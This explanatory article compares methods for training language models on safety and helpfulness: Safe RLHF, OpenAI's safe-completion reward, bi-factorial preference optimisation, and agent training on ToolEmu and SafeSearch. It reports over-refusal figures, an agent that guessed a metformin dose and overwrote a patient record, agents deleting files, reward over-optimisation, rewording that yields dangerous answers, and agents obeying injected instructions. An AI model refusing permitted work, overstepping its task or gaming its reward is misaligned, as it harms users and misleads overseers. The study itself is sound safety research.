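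A test with 83 prompts is too small to rule out rare catastrophic answers, since it would have only about an 8% chance of catching a model that gives a catastrophic answer to one hostile prompt in 1,000. The method also learns from workers' comparisons, which contain little information about how much worse a catastrophic answer is than an ordinary harmful one.

The researchers also tested whether their models could recognise risk in 569 multi-turn conversations. The version with conditional value at risk detected 81% of the unsafe conversations, up from 64% for the starting model. It correctly identified only 49% of the safe ones as safe, up from 40%. Recognising danger in a conversation is a different task from writing a safe answer, so these results are weak evidence of how much harm the model itself would do.

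### Separate ratings or one overall preference?

All these methods are based on the assumption that rating safety and helpfulness separately helps. Two experiments from Peking University compare that approach with asking workers for one overall preference. In the first, Dai and colleagues collected overall preferences on the answers from their first round and used them to train a model with ordinary RLHF. Its helpfulness improved considerably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

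Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with their later dataset and three Alpaca models built on successive generations of Llama. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness (one preference) | Helpfulness (separate) | Harmlessness (one preference) | Harmlessness (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
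| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate ratings gave better results in every case, though the difference in harmlessness was tiny for Alpaca 1. In both experiments, the researchers also changed the training method, using ordinary RLHF for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ratings. The gains could therefore come from clearer labels, the cost limit or both. Workers agree more when they judge the qualities separately, so clearer labels probably explain some of the gains.

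The quality of the data seems to matter more than whether the ratings are separate. Ji and colleagues also trained the three models with Safe RLHF on separate ratings from BeaverTails, an older dataset from the same group. All six win rates were lower than when the models were trained on a single preference from the newer dataset. For Alpaca 2, harmlessness was 63.8% with the older separate ratings and 88.6% with the newer single preference. The newer dataset combined human and AI labelling and contained fewer garbled answers, but the experiment does not show which change helped.

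Like Meta's comparisons with ChatGPT, these win rates don't show how much harm remains.

### A harmful answer with a high safety score

Suppose the policy writes a fourth answer to the question about cleaning products. Answer D is a clear, friendly guide that wrongly lists a dangerous combination as safe. The safety model fails to detect the mistake and scores the answer 0.9, and the helpfulness model scores it 0.95.

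Answer D ranks first under all but one of the rules. It passes the threshold and is the most helpful. It scores 1.85 when the two scores are added and 3.75 when helpfulness counts three times. It would also rank first if the scores were multiplied. The exception is Meta's rule for tagged prompts, which uses only the safety score, so the refusal ranks first with 1.0.

Raising the weight on safety is a poor remedy because C does not score higher than D until safety counts 8.5 times as much as helpfulness. At that weight, a refusal would also score higher than B, the safe and useful answer.

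Better limits don't help either if the cost model also misses the mistake. It would give D a low cost, which would lower the average and leave room for more answers that it correctly scores as harmful. High-Confidence RLHF would measure that misleading average more precisely, and conditional value at risk would leave D out of the worst answers. Rule-based rewards could catch the mistake if the grading model could assess the chemistry, since one of the statements it checks is whether the answer is complete and accurate. Workers who didn't know the chemistry would miss the mistake when they labelled the finished model's answers, and D would count towards the 97.55% of Safe RLHF's answers that they did not label harmful.

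## Does rewarding each answer for safety and helpfulness together reduce harm?

Answer B lists the cleaning products that shouldn't be mixed but gives no proportions. It is arguably the best reply, yet it lost under Meta's rule whether or not the prompt had a safety tag. In August 2025 OpenAI published safe-completion training, a method meant to make answers like B win. It multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, so an answer needs both to earn a high reward. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares it with the company's earlier approach.

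### Why o3's answer depended on the wording

The earlier approach, refusal training, rewarded a model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. The correct choice depended on what the prompt suggested about the user's intent. A correct decision to comply did not limit how much detail the model gave.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two requests to o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both ask for the same technical details of a pyrotechnics set-up. The first is worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 treated it as a calculation in its reasoning and answered in full. The second is blunter. o3's reasoning mentioned explosives and a rule against helping with weapons, and the model refused in one sentence. Either request could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning an attack, and a user who was refused only had to rephrase the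 question.

GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was worded neutrally. It referred the user to professional safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This reply would be less useful than o3's to both a licensed technician and an attacker.

### Multiplying the scores

For each safety-related prompt, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

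where $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ the safety score, both between 0 and 1. An answer that complies fully with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, and a severe or definite violation gets 0. Minor or borderline violations fall in between.

The reward model gives each answer a single helpfulness score, which is high if the answer is either directly or indirectly helpful. An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in some other way, for instance by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative.

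| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the products and the most dangerous proportions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B: names the products to keep apart, without proportions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| C: refuses | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| D: friendly guide that lists a dangerous combination as safe | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |

B now beats A and C without anyone having to tag the prompt or choose a weight. Weights are easy to get wrong. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that take images and text, adds up separate terms for safety, helpfulness and over-refusal. In early experiments that weighted safety and over-refusal about equally, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.

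The product still trades safety against helpfulness. Halving the safety score lowers the reward as much as halving the helpfulness score, so a very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.45. OpenAI describes its aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but a policy violation removes the whole reward only when the safety score is 0. Answer A, with a safety score of 0.2, still gets a higher reward than the plain refusal. If OpenAI squared the safety score before multiplying, A's reward would drop to 0.036, below the refusal's. The way the safety model uses its scale therefore still acts as a weight on safety.

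Indirect helpfulness also matters a great deal. Suppose C explained the danger and told the user where to find warnings on the labels, which raised its helpfulness score to 0.5. Its reward would be 0.5, just below B's. With a helpfulness score of 0.6, its reward would exceed B's, and the policy would learn to refuse politely instead of answering.

A working poison recipe with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, and so does harmless gibberish with a helpfulness score of 0. The reward therefore doesn't penalize a competent but harmful answer any more than a useless one.

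Answer D still scores well above the others, because a safety model that checks for policy violations is unlikely to flag a friendly guide to household cleaning.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations about safety-related topics. Two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only the safe answers.

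OpenAI compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, it trained two models similar to its o4-mini with the same architecture and otherwise the same data, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the other two kinds. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

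In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal gets a 1, a reply that teaches the user something about safety gets a 2, and one that offers useful alternatives gets a 3. A model could refuse as often as before and gain a point or two by adding an explanation and a suggestion, which is what the reward for indirect helpfulness encourages. Some users would still benefit from these explanations and suggestions, because OpenAI's classifier tended to label ambiguous prompts as malicious.

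Three to five human reviewers then made each comparison between answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit topics. This is a better test than the automatic safety grading because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, while the automatic grader applied the kind of policy the models had learned to follow.

| Human ratings | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
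|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.53 lost, 0.30 won | 0.53 won | 0.32 won | 0.56 won |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. Reviewers still rated about one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe. The share of answers with the worst rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

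OpenAI also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. A grader that did not see the policy rated the harm of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. For example, moderate harm that was unlikely counted as low. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the other model's.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all its answers that were moderately or highly harmful was at most about a third of o3's. However, these two models differ in much besides safe-completion training. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

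### Which change made the difference?

The controlled experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's whole package works better than refusal training, but much weaker evidence for the product rule, because the package also included new demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shows a model each prompt with the relevant policy, records its reasoning and answer, and then trains the model to reproduce both without seeing the policy. Refusal training instructed the model to comply or refuse. Under the new method, the model chooses between a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. A model that had learned from the demonstrations to give high-level guidance would write answers like B before it received any reward.

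OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The new policy permits, for example, a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. If the refusal-trained model learned the old version, the two models also differ in the policy they learned.

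To isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, a developer would have to train two models on the same demonstrations and policy, one with $h \times s$ as the reward and the other with a threshold or a weighted sum. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. This is probably because a reply with background and alternatives has more room for a harmful detail than a one-sentence refusal. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably of low severity, which fits its other results.

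OpenAI ran the study on its own models, using private conversations and its own policies, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly. No independent group appears to have repeated the controlled comparison with other models.

### A joint signal without reinforcement learning

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the joint signal. It combines safety and helpfulness in the labels on preference pairs and trains the policy directly on those labels, as DPO does. The labels rank safe, helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones, with harmful and helpful answers last. Unlike the product rule, this ranking places a poison recipe that works below one that doesn't.

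Each pair consists of a more helpful answer $y_1$ and a less helpful answer $y_2$. The label is

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2} I_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} I_2 - \alpha$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, which gives four possible labels:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
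| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

Training then minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model, like $\beta$ in DPO. The fraction measures how far the policy has shifted the odds towards the more helpful answer. With $\tau = 1$, a label of 1 makes the target an increase in those odds by a factor of about 2.7, and a label of −1 makes it an equal decrease.

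If answer A counts as unsafe and B and C as safe, the order from best to worst would be D, B, C, A. D would still come first, but the refusal (C) would now rank above the dangerous answer (A).

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on such labels has the same best policy as reinforcement learning in which the reward is the product of the two scores, with a constant added to each before multiplying. They tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 30,000 about safety. They compared it with DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the same kind of squared loss as their method but with a fixed label. The last column gives the share of answers that a classifier judged harmless when the prompts were meant to provoke harm.

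| Training | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | 13.33 | 95.24% |

The new method is almost as harmless as DPO trained only on safety data, and about three times as helpful. But IPO, which doesn't use joint labels, achieves most of the new method's gain over DPO when trained on the same mixed data. The full method also draws equal numbers of examples from the two datasets for each training step. When the researchers removed this balancing and set $\alpha$ to 0, the harmless share fell to 88.76%, slightly below IPO's, while helpfulness rose to 15.59. Going by these figures, the joint labels helped preserve helpfulness, but much of the reduction in harm came from the squared loss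 and the balanced data.

In a second experiment, the researchers took Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B that already had DPO training, and trained it further on 1,500 harmful prompts. The share of its answers classified as harmless rose from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% when the further training used DPO. The same classifier labelled the training answers and graded the test answers, which may inflate the gain. Neither experiment included a test for over-refusal.

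### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completions". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section with that title, and its main measure is the "safe completion rate". This rate counts any response that the policy does not disallow, including a bare refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, used almost the same definition under the name "not_unsafe", so the newer name is little evidence of how OpenAI trained the model. The GPT-6 Astra section gives test results but no reward formula, so it does not settle whether OpenAI still multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores.

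The July card does show that the tension between safety and helpfulness survived. It reports how four successive models handled biology prompts without the separate monitoring systems that OpenAI adds in its products:

| Model | Safe answers to dual-use prompts | Benign prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 92.6% | 91.7% |
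| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 98.9% |

Each step improved either safety or over-refusal and worsened the other. The tradeoff was quite favorable in the last step, where safety fell by 1.5 points and over-refusal fell by 7.2. It may be avoidable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful on legitimate ones.

Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained on harmless, ambiguous and harmful prompts together, with one judge for all of them. Reinforcement learning tended to make the model better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones. A later stage, in which the model learned from teacher models, reversed both trends. Replacing a safety teacher of 100 billion parameters with one of 501 billion nearly halved over-refusals but slightly worsened results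 on harmful requests.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that teaching models to reason about a user's intent only partly fixes over-refusal. It proposes instead to reward a model for exploring risky interpretations in its reasoning and then returning to a safe answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and refusals better than the other open models of its class and size that the researchers tested.

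### An outside test of dual-use answers

The closest thing to an independent check is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 finished models on 115 sets of prompts written with the help of GPT-5.4. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. The models included GPT-5.4 itself, which the paper describes as having had safe-completion training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and each answer's score was its helpfulness rating if it was safe and 0 if it was not.

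GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56, compared with 0.42 across all the models. A model trained on a product of safety and helpfulness has some advantage on a test that multiplies them. On safety alone, GPT-5.4 averaged about the same as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller and older model, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of a task. Its clearest advantage was in helpfulness, as in OpenAI's human ratings.

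The results for dual-use prompts cast doubt on the high-level guidance that OpenAI's method teaches. Across all the models, 22% of answers addressed the requested topic only in general terms, and the grader judged 58% of these unsafe. It judged 52% of direct answers unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task concretely. Models may resort to generalities when a request is especially dangerous, so an overview may not be riskier than a direct answer to the same prompt. Still, leaving out the procedure is often not enough to make an answer safe. Answer B omits the proportions but still tells a would-be poisoner which products to combine, so its safety score of 0.9 may be too high.

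The exact rates are uncertain. When people checked a sample of another model's answers, the grader's harm ratings on dual-use prompts differed from theirs by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 points among the people themselves.

Rewording a request can still change whether the answer is safe. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, safety depended on the wording. GPT-5.4's best and worst scores on the same request differed by 0.27 on average, but by only 0.08 when Uppaal and colleagues counted safe answers alone, so most of the variation came from unsafe answers. A user who dislikes a careful reply can therefore still sometimes get a dangerous one by rewording the request, as OpenAI's example with o3 showed.

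## Do the same ratings work when a model acts through tools?

A dangerous answer in a chat does harm only if someone acts on it. An agent is a language model that can also operate software, such as email, banking or medical records systems, so it can do the harm itself. This can happen even when the request is legitimate, so refusing is often the wrong response. A rater therefore has to judge the full record of the agent's actions, called a trajectory, instead of a single answer.

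In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (March 2026, revised in August), Plaut studied what happens when a developer trains agents on safety and helpfulness ratings of such records.

### A larger dose of metformin

The study uses ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark with 144 tasks. A second language model simulates the tools by writing a plausible result for each action. A third model, the evaluator, scores the trajectory separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests deserve help, but they leave out information or carry a hidden risk. One user wants files deleted because the disk is almost full but doesn't say which files matter. Another wants a fire crew sent to a burning building, where refusing could be the most dangerous response.

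In a third task, the user asks for a change to a patient's record because "she needs a larger dosage of Metformin now", but gives no dose. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, first tried to change the record without reading it and got an error. It then found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day and overwrote it with a guess of 1,500 mg twice a day. The evaluator gave this trajectory 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the new dose and got 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

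The helpfulness rating of 3 is doubtful because nobody had checked whether the user wanted 1,500 mg. If that dose was wrong, the agent had not completed the task either.

### What the evaluator graded

ToolEmu's original helpfulness score partly measured safety, because its prompt was essentially about whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut deleted every reference to safety from the prompt and added nothing, so the new score measures only how fully the agent carried out the request. In the training data, the new helpfulness score and the safety score were almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$, so one score explains about 1% of the variation in the other). But these data mix strong and weak models, and strong models may do better on both scores, which could hide a trade-off within each model.

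For the safety score, the evaluator also had information that the agent lacked. Each task comes with a list of what the request leaves out, which outcomes could be harmful and which actions could cause them. An evaluator with this list has been told that the dose is missing before it reads the trajectory. When Qwen 3 32B, one of the two evaluators, worked as an agent and graded its own trajectories with the list, it gave them only about 1.7 for safety. Developers who monitor real agents would rarely have such a list, so their raters could miss the same risks as the agent.

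However, ignorance doesn't fully explain the guessed dose, because the request was visibly missing information and the safety-trained model noticed this without a list. All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, and they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information.

The safety score also misses some kinds of harm. It covers only the agent's tool calls, so dangerous advice in the final message doesn't count. Risky actions that fail usually don't count either, which makes a clumsy agent look safer than a competent one. Under a literal reading of the rubric, an agent that does nothing would score 3, even if it had refused to send the fire crew.

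The evaluator can also raise false alarms. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures flagged in the original ToolEmu work to be real risks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is a benchmark that gives vague instructions to agents that manage software. It avoids some of this uncertainty by checking the state of the system, where a wrong guess can show up as a deleted branch of code.

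### Training on one rating, then the other

Plaut ran 27 models (two of them variants of others) on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 trajectories. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini each scored every trajectory for safety and helpfulness. Plaut formed preference pairs from trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some models trained on safety pairs, some on helpfulness pairs, some on one kind and then the other, and some on pairs ranked by the average of the two scores.

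The training pairs came from half of the tasks, and the test used the other half. If a model was trained on one evaluator's scores, the other evaluator scored it on the test.

The table averages the published scores over the four models and both evaluators, using the setting that let the models change more ($\beta = 0.05$). It also includes GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training trajectories, for comparison. GPT-5.1's scores cover all 144 tasks.

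| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Average of both | 2.13 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.1, no further training | 2.35 | 2.54 |

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo the safety training, as earlier research on chat models suggested. To measure how much survived, the study uses a persistence score:

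$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

$S$ means training on safety only, $H$ means training on helpfulness only, and $S,H$ means training on safety and then helpfulness. Persistence is 0 if helpfulness training erased the whole safety gain and 1 if it erased none of it. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gain survived. In the opposite order, persistence was 0.11, so safety training erased 89% of the difference that helpfulness training had made.

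But the helpfulness training may have been weak. On its own, it left the models' average helpfulness at about 2.2, where it started. Training that did make the models more helpful might undo the safety gains. Plaut considers this unlikely but has not ruled it out.

### Why did joint training fail to achieve both?

Training on the average of the two scores made the models safer and less helpful, much like the other methods that included safety. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Yet GPT-5.1's trajectories showed that an agent could do well on both, for example by using the tools to find the missing information before acting or by offering the user clear options.

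Plaut suggests there may have been too little joint data. There were between 2,093 and 3,580 joint pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate rating, and Plaut went through the joint pairs three times to compensate.

The way Plaut selected the pairs was probably a bigger problem than their number. A joint pair needed a gap of at least 2 points between average ratings, which is 4 points between totals. A perfect trajectory scores 6 in total, so it could only be paired with one that scored 2 or less. A complete refusal usually scores 3, all of it for safety, and the guessed dose scores 4. So no joint pair could teach a model to prefer the ideal trajectory to such a refusal or to a reckless success. The guessed dose could also be the preferred trajectory in a pair, if the alternative scored zero for both safety and helpfulness.

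Joint training also scored slightly lower than safety training (1.90 against 1.94) on the average it was meant to raise. If a real conflict between the two qualities were the only obstacle, joint training should at least have matched safety training on that average.

The size of the trade-off also depended on the raters. Models jointly trained on GPT-5 mini's scores and tested by Qwen 3 32B gained 0.92 points of safety and lost 0.90 of helpfulness. With the evaluators swapped, the models gained about 0.65 points of safety and lost 0.19 of helpfulness. The swap changed both the training labels and the test, so either could be responsible, but a fixed conflict between safety and helpfulness would not explain such a large difference.

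Some conflict between safety and helpfulness is still built into the ratings. When only the user knows the right dose, the agent should ask, but ToolEmu ends the task when the agent asks. Asking then gets about 2 for helpfulness, while guessing gets 3. If a simulated user could reply, the agent could finish the task and possibly earn full marks on both.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), an earlier ToolEmu study that Plaut co-wrote, seems to show that the conflict between safety and helpfulness is small. The researchers told 12 models to quit whenever they lacked the information to act safely. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, yet its helpfulness hardly changed.

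The helpfulness prompt probably explains much of that result. Bonagiri and colleagues followed ToolEmu's evaluation method, and if they kept the original prompt, unsafe trajectories were already marked down for helpfulness, so quitting could lower their scores only a little further. GPT-4o mini scored 0.94 for helpfulness in their study and 2.44 in Plaut's, with Qwen 3 32B as the evaluator in both. The instruction to quit also didn't improve the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, so small models may need training to benefit from it.

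### Is DPO the problem?

In Plaut's study, most of the trajectories in the fixed DPO data came from other models, whereas reinforcement learning would have scored the policy's own new mistakes. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using the same reward. Each trajectory's reward was a weighted average of scores for the safety of its tool calls, the safety of the inputs to those calls, the safety of its final response, and its helpfulness. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy attempts each task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

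With GRPO, the average risk score of Qwen3-8B on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With DPO, risk fell only to 37.6% and accuracy fell to 60.7%. Two other models could barely use tools after DPO.

This is fairly good evidence that DPO contributed to Plaut's result, but the comparison has weaknesses. Loye and colleagues took all the DPO pairs from Qwen3-8B, including those for the two models that collapsed. They also used the same learning rate for DPO as for GRPO, which may not have suited DPO. They did not test on ToolEmu, and their ordinary tool-use tasks measure competence and contain no hidden dangers. In one example closer to ToolEmu, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". The GRPO version with the full reward asked for confirmation, while most of the other trained versions deleted files.

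### Search agents

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent more dangerous if the reward covers only usefulness. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. Harm here means answering a harmful request, unlike in most of ToolEmu. The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to two sets of such requests, and how accurately it answered trivia questions.

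| System | Harmful (Redteaming Resistance Benchmark) | Harmful (StrongREJECT) | Correct (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search, no further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search, trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| SafeSearch without the reward for queries | 8.9% | 5.8% | 54.7% |

Access to search nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Training for correct answers with PPO, as shown in the table, raised it further. With GRPO, the same training reduced harmful answers to 23.0% and 20.0%, still above the rates without search. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found more generally that training on agent data that look harmless can make models less safe.

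SafeSearch mixes trivia questions with harmful requests. On a trivia question, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. On a harmful request, a safe answer earns its helpfulness score, from 1 to 4, and an unsafe one gets −1.5. OpenAI's safe-completion training for chat uses a similar joint reward but gives an unsafe answer zero. SafeSearch also gives the agent a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. Removing these query rewards and penalties, which have a weight of only 0.01, roughly quadrupled the harmful answers on the first test.

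Blocking unsafe queries without retraining the agent hardly helped, and filtering out unsafe documents didn't help much either. The agent could still write a harmful answer from harmless sources. *COMPASS* (2026), a later method for search agents, criticises SafeSearch for supervising the agent's queries but not its other intermediate steps.

After SafeSearch training, the agent ran searches for 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after training for correct answers alone. Searching less may be sensible for harmful requests, but the researchers did not test whether the agent also refused harmless ones. The same language model appears to have supplied the safety reward and graded the test, so the rates of 2.2% and 0.2% may be too favourable. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 14% to 15% of answers on these two tests were still harmful after SafeSearch training.

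### Comparing whole trajectories

A score for the final outcome can miss when the harm happened. An agent might obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, open a sensitive file and only then stop. Its final refusal looks much like that of an agent that stopped immediately. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) therefore compared trajectories, judging safety and appropriateness together. The policy attempts each task four times, and a language model compares every pair of trajectories and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each trajectory's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The agents also learn to write an explicit safety check before risky actions.

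When the researchers replaced the comparisons with a separate score for each trajectory, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and its score on the harmless tasks it attempted fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Training with the full method halved the model's harm score and improved its performance on harmless tasks, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose only from 13% to 15%.

Phi-4, which Plaut also trained, was far more cautious before training and refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training lowered this to 19%, but refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%, and the success rate of attacks that hid instructions in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

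## What happens when a model is optimised hard against its raters?

Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer sensibly, but one answer in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and gets the highest score. A developer who samples four answers and keeps the top-scoring one will select the dangerous advice about 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 samples this happens 63% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. Drawing more samples makes the developer more likely to select an answer the reward model has misjudged, even though the reward model is no less accurate.

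Over-optimisation means optimising so hard for a high score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It can happen with both reinforcement learning and sampling. One result is over-refusal. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that over-refusal kept rising after the safety reward had almost reached its maximum.

### The score rises and the quality falls

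Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated this model as a "gold" standard that was right by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

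The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce them, and both differ between the two methods. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its peak distance under that method. The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then held for up to 60,000.

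Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise with a third as much variance, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high scores would then raise the gold score, on average, by three-quarters as much as the smaller model's score, however hard the developer selected. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, a reward model can learn to favour length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where extra length helps.

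The usual defence is to penalise the model for drifting away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the smaller reward models than policies trained without it, but their gold scores were no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

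Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. Fresh comparisons should also help, because a new reward model can learn from the kinds of answers the policy now gives. If the same total distance is split into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. The researchers did not test this prediction, which rests on simplifying assumptions, but it supports training in rounds, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF.

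Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they caution that the curves may not hold for a model capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

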